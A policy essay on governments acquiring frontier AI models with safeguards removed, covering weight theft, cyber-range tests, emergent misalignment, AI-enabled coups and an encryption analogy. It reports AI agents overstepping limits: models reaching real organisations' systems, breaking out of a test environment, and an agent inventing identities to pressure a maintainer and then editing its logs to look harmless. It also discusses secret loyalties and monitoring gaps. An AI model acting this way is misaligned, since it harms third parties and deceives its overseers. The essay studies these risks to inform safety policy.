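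At OpenAI, the suspect was an insider. On 30 September the company found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested one of its engineers the following week. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge covers only the interception of conversations, and the criminal complaint gives no intended use for any recordings.

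A microphone can pick up the know-how for training a model, though not the weights themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of attacking such knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A rival that learned enough to train an equally capable model could leave out the safeguards, so it would not need to steal an unrestricted variant.

### What a model can do with its safeguards off

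The best recent evidence of the stakes is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models and ran them against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the research part of the network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

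| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. As recently as April, AISI had reported that a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

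*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reasons for caution about the results. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team was watching it or responding to the attack. The testers had to switch off one of Windows's defences because it clashed with their set-up, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding them.

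Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is compatible with AISI's result if Irregular's hardest targets were better defended than Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

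These numbers measure what a thief or intruder could get from an unrestricted variant, which is more than the public gets. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber work, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when the model complies, a public user must also get past the filters and avoid losing their account.

The results also make RAND's table look dated. It classifies attackers by people, time and money, on the assumption that skill is scarce. The $10,000 budget it lists for a lone professional at SL2 would now pay for about 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who obtains a model without safeguards may therefore be better equipped to steal the next one.

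### Copies and years

The more copies of the weights there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets out. If each copy has a yearly chance *p* of getting out, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies gets out within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one loss in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, with one copy, and 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with five. One loss is as serious as several, because a thief who has one copy can make any number of others.

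The figure of 1% is made up, and nobody has the data to replace it. The other assumptions are also wrong in ways that matter:

- **Independence.** Five copies on similar servers share the same flaws, and one corrupt administrator may have access to several. If a single breach would always expose all five together, the ten-year risk is about 10%, the same as for one copy.
- **Equal risk.** A copy in a guarded data centre is safer than one at a field base. Each new site may also endanger the others, since more people know where the files are and how they travel.
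- **Constant risk.** Attackers are getting better tools quickly, so the risk in the fifth year may be well above the risk in the first.

Deleting a model sooner also reduces the risk. In this calculation, five copies deleted after two years carry the same 10% risk as one copy kept for ten. An enforced deletion date may therefore reduce the risk as much as an expensive improvement in security. The laboratory's own copies also count, including any helpful-only model it keeps for testing.

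### Open-weight models and ageing models

The most common objection is that this danger already exists. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download and retrain them. Researchers have repeatedly found that retraining can quickly remove a model's trained refusals. If criminals can already get a model that refuses nothing, guarding one more seems pointless.

The same finding applies to a stolen commercial model, since the thief could probably remove its refusals quickly. Stealing an unrestricted variant is therefore only somewhat worse than stealing the same model's ordinary weights, in that it saves the thief some work. Most of the added risk of theft comes from the extra copies, on extra networks, that a state's demand creates. The missing safeguards matter much more when an intruder can only send prompts to a hosted model, because that intruder cannot retrain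 it.

How much the theft of a model matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the network that both Astra models took over, so one step between a single company's models can be the difference between failure and reliable success. A thief would gain a great deal from stealing Astra if he could otherwise download only something like Sol, but almost nothing if a free model could do the same work as Astra.

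Experts disagree about the size of that gap. KIRO 7 reports that in June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives wrote to the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the difference. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap.

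Booz Allen's result also bears on a second objection, that a stolen model soon falls behind, because the thief can keep improving the software around the weights. The weights themselves don't change, while laboratories release better models every few months. But a better model makes the stolen one less useful only against defenders who have used the better one to fix their systems, and many will be slow to do so. EternalBlue, for example, did most of its known damage after Microsoft had released the patch.

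Some knowledge becomes outdated even more slowly. A software company can send out an update within days, but nobody can protect people from a pathogen that quickly. If an unrestricted variant could help someone make a biological weapon, it would remain dangerous long after its programming ability had become mediocre by newer standards.

### Misuse by people with permission

None of these precautions would stop an official who is allowed to use the model from misusing it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of twelve confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, including several in which they spied on partners or former partners. Some cases came to light only because the employee admitted the misuse. The total is small for an agency of that size, but it excludes any misuse that went undetected.

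The most serious version of this worry is that people at the top could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that is more broadly capable than humans could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that security tests do not catch. A small group could also keep superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy and hacking to itself.

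An unrestricted variant matters most directly when AI replaces staff who could refuse orders. A model trained to refuse plainly illegal orders preserves some of the check that soldiers provide when they disobey, but a helpful-only model obeys whoever has the password. Secret loyalties are a different problem, because a developer could hide one in a model that otherwise refuses correctly.

There are serious objections to this argument. It concerns systems more capable than today's, and no current model can staff an army or run a ministry. In a real constitutional crisis, both sides would claim to be the lawful government, and a model might refuse to help the side that really is. Trained refusals also shift power to the people who train the model. Davidson and his co-authors worry about the heads of AI companies as well as the heads of governments, so their argument gives no reason to let a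 company decide alone what a state may do. The Pentagon makes a similar point when it complains about a private veto.

Someone trying to seize power with an AI would also be in danger from the AI itself. They would have to trust it with work they could no longer trust people to do, and with few people left to check it, a model with its own aims would have an unusually good opportunity to pursue them.

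The remedies for theft and for abuse of power partly conflict. To prevent theft, a state should keep one copy in one place with very few users. To prevent a coup, Davidson and his co-authors want several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A state can ease the conflict by letting several bodies use one hosted model and letting someone outside the chain of command read the logs. Anthropic cannot provide this outside check for Claude Gov because it cannot see what its monitor records, so only the government can notice abuse by its own staff.

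### Side effects of removing safety training

Training a model to stop refusing requests can also change its other behavior, because the same weights produce everything the model does.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The retrained model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none.

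In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had requested it for a security lesson. That copy did not turn hostile. The likely explanation is that a model learns what kind of assistant would act as the examples do, and helping a teacher doesn't imply malice the way secretly sabotaging a user does.

Retraining can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even retraining on ordinary, harmless material made models somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests. An agency that adapts a model to its own documents, as NSPM-11 allows, could therefore move further along the scale of access than it intended.

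A helpful-only model need not be malicious. Its developer rewards it for doing what the user asks, which is closer to training a model to write insecure code when a user requests it for a security class than to training it to insert flaws secretly. Laboratories have used such models in their tests for years. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers found that a small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the effect that Betley and colleagues had described, which suggests that a developer who looks for the problem can often repair it.

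But safety training covers more than refusals. It also teaches a model to be honest about what it has done and to stay within the task it was given, and a military user needs both. Even models that have had this training sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. These incidents show that a capable model with a hacking task can reach systems nobody directed it to, though they are not evidence that missing safety training was to blame.

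A government that orders an unrestricted variant cannot rely on the developer's tests of the public model, because retraining makes the variant a different model. Somebody has to test whether the variant is honest and stays within its orders, and test it again whenever an agency retrains it.

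## Where does the comparison with encryption hold, and where does it fail?

People apply the history of encryption to AI in two arguments. The first is about keeping a technology from spreading, and compares limits on who may use frontier models to the old export rules for encryption. The second is about weakening a product for the state, and compares a model without safeguards to a backdoor. An unrestricted variant of a model raises both issues, because a state would have to get it made and then stop others from copying it. But the two arguments rely on different parts of the history of encryption, and some parts fit AI models better than others.

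### What people have used the comparison for

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and called encryption a "cautionary tale". Encryption and AI both have civilian and military uses, and both end products are information that people can copy. He therefore cautioned policymakers about any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He also thought that controls on encryption worked at first because people agreed to them. In 1979 the NSA, which had tried to stop public funding of cryptography research, began discussing its concerns openly with universities, and they accepted a limited security review of their work. That agreement later broke down, and eventually the controls did too.

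Two years later, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, also concluded that the export rules had failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software. Both works cite the same history, *Privacy on the Line* by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, so their conclusions are less independent than they look. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues more broadly that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

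The argument from the failure of encryption export rules fits open-weight models well, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but it fits a variant with secret weights poorly. The rules tried to contain mathematics that academics had already published, and a competent programmer abroad could turn a paper into a working cipher. Nobody can rebuild a particular company's weights from a paper, so the failure of the export rules is weak evidence about whether a state could keep those weights secret.

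The collapse of the June 2026 order against Anthropic is weak evidence too. Foreign Policy in Focus attributed it to comparable capabilities still being available elsewhere. But the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials had acted because someone bypassed the existing ones. If those reports are right, the order ended at least partly because it had achieved its purpose.

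*From Clipper Chips to Claude*, by three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, uses the history to make the second argument. They wrote it days after Hegseth's ultimatum to warn against his demand, which they described as the removal of Claude's safety guardrails. The talks were in fact about two bans in a usage policy. Their central claim, which is specific enough to test, is that changing the safety design "for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities that affect all users".

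### Whom does the weakening expose?

The comparison mostly fails on the question of who is harmed. Encryption protects the person who uses it, so a weak cipher exposes its own users, such as callers on GEA-1 phones or railways with TEA1 radios. The safeguards on a model mainly protect other people from its user. If an agency's unrestricted variant leaks, the victims will be companies that a thief hacks with it or people the thief attacks with a weapon it helped design, most of whom will never have used the model.

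The two technologies therefore create different incentives. Fear of losing foreign customers was a major reason key escrow ended, because those customers could refuse to buy products containing Clipper. Nobody exposed to an unrestricted AI model can refuse it. The agency gets the benefit, outsiders bear most of the risk, and no customer has a reason to complain to the vendor.

The difference also changes which outcome is safe. Strong encryption makes people safer as it spreads, except when criminals and spies use it, so opponents of the export rules could argue that openness improved security. It is much harder to argue that everyone would be safer if everyone had a model that refuses nothing. Vermeer judges that the national security risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller than those people now consider for AI.

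The comparison works better for misuse by the state. Under key escrow, a dishonest official could have listened to people who had done nothing wrong. An official with an unrestricted model could compile files on such people, who would be no more likely to find out. The Jones Walker lawyers add that a compromised AI system can also decide what should happen, while a backdoored phone only reveals what somebody said. That is true of models that act on their own, but an analyst who asks a model to summarise a document still makes the decision.

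### Does a separate variant endanger users of the ordinary model?

Export modes endangered people who used strong encryption because the strong and weak versions shared a handshake (in FREAK) or a session key (in the attack through A5/2). The Jones Walker lawyers' claim depends on whether an unrestricted variant and the public model share anything similar.

Someone who chats with the public version of Claude doesn't negotiate in a handshake over which model will answer, so an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network cannot make the conversation fall back on an unrestricted copy in a classified data centre. If a company ran both versions on one service and chose between them by an account setting, an attacker who changed the setting could get the version with weaker safeguards. But the attacker would normally do this to use that version themselves, and other customers' filters would stay in place.

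The unrestricted and public versions of a model may share most or all of their weights, and an attack on one model sometimes works on another. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues found that prompts they had developed against open models also got past the refusals of several commercial ones, though they seldom worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Someone who stole the unrestricted version could study it at leisure, without an account that the company might close. The thief might then find ways to misuse the public version, or to harm ordinary users by writing web pages that trick their AI agents into acting against them.

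There is no public case of this with a stolen variant, and a thief who took the ordinary weights could study those just as well. The separate variant adds danger mainly because it is another copy to steal. The lawyers' principle therefore holds for a weakness built into a shared product, such as the Clipper chip, but mostly fails for a separate model.

Satellite navigation, which Woodward and Rogoyski also discuss, is a closer precedent in this respect. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, while its own forces could use the precise one. The military version did not make civilian receivers less safe. But other countries worried that Washington could deny them the service in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems. By analogy, a state that keeps the best models for itself should expect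 its allies to build alternatives, even if its own copy never leaks.

### How long does the danger last?

The state's advantage shrinks over time with both weakened encryption and unrestricted AI models, but the harm grows in the first case and shrinks in the second. Export-grade encryption became more dangerous each year as computers got faster, and by the time researchers published the FREAK attack, breaking a key cost about $100. A stolen model matters less each year because more people can get an equally good one without stealing it.

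The speed of that change depends partly on training methods. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, even if chips got no cheaper, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million to match after two years and about $5.5 million after five. The exact figures are doubtful because the estimate comes from past trends and covers only the final training run. Still, the lead a thief gains probably lasts for years at most, whereas SSLv2 was still exposing web servers two decades after its release.

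A stolen model can still do harm even if its lead is shorter, especially where defences improve slowly. The comparison with old ciphers that stayed in use for decades is much closer for models that can help with biological weapons.

### Is the asset a small key or a large file?

A cap on outgoing traffic could delay the theft of a model's weights for days but would barely slow the theft of an encryption key, because the key is far smaller. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, short enough for a spy to memorise. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 billion times as much as the key.

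A model is easier to guard than a database of escrowed keys. Escrow agents would have had to hand out secret keys at short notice, whereas a model's operator can answer requests at any hour without sending out the weights. A thief would also need expensive computers to run a large model, though a foreign intelligence agency or a rival company would have them.

The large size of a model's file protects it less than it seems to, because intruders do not always need the file. A stolen password or session token is as small as an encryption key, and either may be enough to use a hosted model until somebody notices.

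Model weights are harder to steal than encryption keys because the files are much larger, but losing them is worse. The owner of a stolen key can usually replace it and protect later messages, whereas training a new model does not disable the stolen one. Stolen weights are also useful by themselves, while a thief with somebody's Clipper key would still have had to intercept that person's calls.

### Can outsiders inspect it?

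Outsiders found most of the encryption weaknesses in this history, including those in Clipper and GEA-1, though often after a long delay. A cipher is a short set of instructions, and once it is public, a mathematician anywhere can check it.

Nobody can check a large model in that way. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that at a hearing on 30 July, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers were defending the exclusion of Anthropic, but their description applies to every vendor's model.

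The department does test the models it buys. According to the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with what people would answer. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. The court pointed out that the government had not explained in the record why the tests would miss hidden biases. The government could fairly reply that a test covers only the prompts somebody thought of. In the Juniper case, no amount of testing the generator's output would have revealed the intruder's change.

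Open review gradually made ciphers more trustworthy, but model weights have no equivalent yet, so the comparison with encryption fails on this point. An unrestricted variant on a classified network would be even harder to review, because the academics and hobbyists who find faults in public models would never see it. If the Pentagon cannot properly evaluate a commercial model that millions of people use, it will have even more trouble with a version that only its own staff use.

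### Can rivals supply a substitute?

The supply of frontier models is far more concentrated than the supply of encryption was in 1999, when hundreds of foreign companies sold it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, according to which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier models, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Training costs have multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Vermeer lists high barriers to entry as a feature of nuclear technology that encryption lacked, and in this respect the best models look more like nuclear technology.

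But Moonshot and others give their weights away, so a user who could never afford to train such a model can still run one. In July British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of the leading closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws on which the model could run code of its choice, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
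| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski list this as a caveat, because ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. But testing without them gives the right comparison for a thief deciding whether to steal an unrestricted variant. The results suggest that in July the free substitute was useful but clearly worse. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

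The supply of substitutes also depends on governments. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future models, and that reports circulated in July of American plans to limit access to Chinese models. A coalition including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta responded with a public statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Opponents of the encryption controls made a similar case, but encryption is purely defensive, while the coalition was asking for a tool that can also be used to attack. Many of the signatories sell or build on open models.

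In the 1990s, substitutes weakened the U.S. government's position because foreign buyers could avoid American encryption products. Substitutes now help the government if it wants an unrestricted variant of an AI model, because it is the buyer and has at least eight suppliers for its classified networks. A company that refuses may be able to withhold its own model, but it cannot prevent the government from getting a similar one.

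### Is a refusal a kind of protection?

The comparison also assumes that removing a safeguard reduces protection. This is nearly always true of encryption, since a shorter key doesn't protect anyone better. It is less clear for a model's refusals, which are judgements about what a user should have and can be wrong.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticised Anthropic along these lines in its commentary on the dispute. It doubted that a company could reliably build social controls into a technical system, because the system has too little information about the situation. It gave Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example. The group thought the Pentagon had a legitimate concern that a built-in restriction might stop it from doing necessary work.

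Such complaints help explain why step 2 caused so little controversy. But the group also thought Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The group feared automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines, and argued that loose rules make it worse. It also wanted companies to have a larger role in governing AI and legal protection from retaliation.

If a model's built-in judgement is removed, the customer has to supply its own. The Jones Walker lawyers question whether the Pentagon can. They write that the department licensed xAI's Grok for military use in 2025, although the system had called itself "MechaHitler" and produced neo-Nazi imagery in response to routine prompts. The department announced no review of how it had chosen the system. It may have done one privately, but outsiders have little reason to assume that its internal checks would replace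 the ones it wanted removed from the model.

### Backdoor or stockpile?

Much of the disagreement about the analogy comes from confusing hidden access to a shared system with a dangerous file in storage. Clipper, Dual EC and the Athens wiretap software were all means of access inside products that other people relied on, and "backdoor" describes them well. An unrestricted model in a government data centre is more like EternalBlue, a file that an agency kept for its own use.

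| | Backdoor | Stored exploit | Stored unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state holds | a way into a product that others use | a program that exploits a particular flaw | a general tool |
| Who is at risk before a leak | everyone who uses the product | everyone whose software has the flaw | people against whom officials misuse it |
| What an outsider needs | the secret, or control of the mechanism | a copy | a copy and powerful computers, or a way to log in |
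| What ends the danger after a leak | repairing or replacing the product | a patch | nothing directly, though better defences and newer models reduce it |

In one respect, keeping an exploit is worse than keeping a model. To keep an exploit working, an agency has to leave the flaw open on its own citizens' computers, as the NSA did with Windows for more than five years. Storing a model doesn't require this, and the agency can use the model to find flaws and report them.

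In most other respects, a stolen model is worse than a stolen exploit such as EternalBlue. A patch could stop EternalBlue because it depended on a single flaw. A capable model can look for new flaws, so no patch disables it, and it can do more than hack. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. It has no such choice with a model, because no manufacturer could make the stolen copy harmless. The state can only decide whether to have the model, how many copies to keep and when to delete them.

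Vermeer's account of nuclear technology fits a stored model in this respect. He writes that failures to protect nuclear secrets were irreversible, and that determined rivals could reach the same result through their own research anyway. Governments therefore concentrated on materials and tests that they could monitor. Running a stolen model requires no rare material, but it does require powerful computers, which are easier to track than the file.

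The five steps of access differ in whether they resemble a backdoor or a stockpile. A wider contract permission (step 1) is neither, because it doesn't change the technology. Filters that a vendor relaxes on request (step 3) come closest to a backdoor, because whoever controls the setting controls a live service. A variant that a laboratory lends for testing (step 4) is a small, temporary stockpile, while one that a state keeps (step 5) is a stockpile that may be permanent. A model tuned to refuse less (step 2) is a milder form of stockpile.

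### When the state fears the vendor's backdoor

In the Anthropic dispute, the state was a user that feared the company had kept a way into Claude, whereas in the encryption disputes the state had wanted a way into other people's products and their users had feared that access. Its position in the Anthropic dispute was like that of the governments that bought rigged machines from Crypto AG, or the agencies that installed Juniper's firewalls. Those buyers trusted products they could not fully examine, and some of them were wrong to do so.

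The particular fear was mistaken, since Anthropic cannot reach Claude Gov after delivery. But customers should not have to rely on a vendor's promise that nobody else can get in, a principle that privacy campaigners of the 1990s would have recognised. Trump made it policy in his June memorandum, which directed agencies to make sure that no company can alter or disable their AI systems without approval. A government that applies this principle to its own systems is badly placed to tell Apple's customers to accept a hidden way into theirs.

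A refusal that a company announces is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden by definition. A secret instruction for Claude to fail during a war would have been one. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's trained restrictions as a reason for concern, but the department knew about them, could test for them, and could buy something else if they made Claude unsuitable.

The America First Policy Institute argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. This argument does not depend on a backdoor. Thayer wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, put the institute's position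 more broadly, saying that private companies should not dictate the terms of war. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, from groups that included former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians. Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting the government, which won.

His argument is about who should decide, and little in the history of encryption counts against it. Elected governments were entitled to make policy on exports and wiretaps in the 1990s, and a company's engineers had no better claim to do so. But that right did not make the governments' decisions safe, since officials acting for an elected government set the 40-bit limit, which still left Americans' own web connections open to attack 15 years after it ended.

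## How else can a government get what it needs?

Governments want models with fewer safeguards mainly to measure what malicious users could do with a model, to defend their own networks, and to do intelligence and military work that ordinary safeguards block. For each need, at least one arrangement already exists that does not give the state a permanent unrestricted variant. The risk of each arrangement depends on how many copies of the weights it creates, who holds them, when access ends, who logs the model's use, and whether anyone outside the agency can check that use.

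### Borrowing a model to test it

A tester needs answers from a model with its safeguards off, but seldom needs a copy of its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information and may let the tester retrain the model on other data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Each level allows more thorough tests than the one before, but creates more risk.

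Hurel and colleagues favour giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time, and list persistent access as one of seven risks. Their work, which Google supported, covers private evaluators, not government regulators. But the same principles suit a government office, which foreign spies have at least as much reason to attack.

It is unclear how far CAISI, the US testing office, follows them. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also cover tests after a model's release. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, but NIST did not say in its announcement whose computers the models run on, how long CAISI has access, whether it deletes copies, or how it vets evaluators from other agencies. So outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI stores the weights or only sends prompts to a developer's servers, which would be much safer.

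Outsiders know more about AISI, the British testing institute, largely because one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026 it ran seven models on simulated networks, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

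Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about one in five of its 43 runs. That rate probably does not apply elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts that others had left online, and a faulty prompt led some to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no system for watching the tests live. It is now building one and will require testers to justify any use of the open internet. It also plans a review by METR, an independent evaluator. A shorter loan or a stricter list of staff would not have prevented the incident, because the danger came from what the models did during an authorised test.

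A government that borrows models also depends on the lender. In April AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, according to CEPA, a think tank. But in September Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times story, gives no reason for the decision. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

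### Vetted access for defenders

Finding a hole in your own network takes the same skills as finding one in somebody else's, so filters against hacking also hinder defenders. Anthropic responds by offering Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered restricted questions put to Fable 5. Project Glasswing, the programme for vetted Mythos users, began with about 20 organisations and had grown to at least 150 by June, including banks and software companies. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar scheme for security specialists.

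Glasswing partners use a hosted model, so they have no copy of the weights to lose. But each partner has logins that somebody could steal or misuse. If each of 150 organisations had an illustrative 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one intrusion within a year would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

Vetted access makes small breaches more likely but a permanent loss less likely, because a company can close a stolen account. That is usually a good tradeoff as long as somebody notices the breaches, which Anthropic apparently failed to do with Mythos Preview.

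An agency that relies on vetted access gives up some secrecy and control. To examine a classified network with a hosted model, it would have to send details of the network to the vendor's servers or have the vendor install the model on the network. The vendor also decides who qualifies for access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone who is excluded can appeal. It adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received.

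### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified measure of hacking ability. The order requires appropriate protection against leaks and insiders, and states that it does not create a licensing system.

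The detailed framework is secret. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that the models would be stored in high-security environments, with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form. Such models would normally have their safeguards, so the framework does not seem to require unrestricted variants. But testers would need at least the filters switched off to measure a model's full hacking ability.

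This may be the best-controlled American arrangement, but outsiders cannot verify this. The order does not require agencies to delete anything when the 30 days end. According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final framework, and the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

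The system also may not be very voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI complied, and officials cleared the model for wider release in July.

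The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses models without public rules or court review. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but its description fits what happened to GPT-5.6. Officials may still have had a good reason to intervene, since a source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. A government can demand access more openly, however. RUSI points out, for example, that a published law lets the EU's AI Office require access to models.

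### Intelligence and military work

When a model refuses an analyst's legitimate request, the analyst usually needs it to stop refusing that kind of request, not every kind. The developer can make that narrower change, as with Claude Gov and the version tailored for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency then cannot be certain that the model will never refuse, and may have to wait for the developer to fix a new problem.

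A contract can also set out exceptions in advance, which would answer Emil Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation. It could list situations in which a ban does not apply, such as defence against incoming missiles, and name an official who may invoke the exception at once, with someone else reviewing the decision afterwards. The review needs real consequences for abuse, unlike Clipper's rules, which did not let a suspect exclude evidence that officials had obtained by breaking them. But no list will cover every emergency, and a commander in an unforeseen one would still have to break the contract or wait.

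A vendor that runs the monitoring, as OpenAI does, can notice misuse that an agency would prefer to overlook. But the agency then has to trust the vendor's cleared staff with sensitive work and accept that the vendor can block requests. Claude Gov's monitor avoids both problems, but its scores never leave the government. An inspector general with access to those scores could provide an outside check without giving Anthropic any control.

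### Limits set by Congress

Contract limits bind only the company that negotiated them, and an agency can buy from a more accommodating company. A statute would apply no matter which model the agency bought.

Several Democratic senators proposed legal limits on military AI after the Anthropic dispute began. Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Defense Department from three uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons and conducting mass surveillance at home, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Adam Schiff drafted limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

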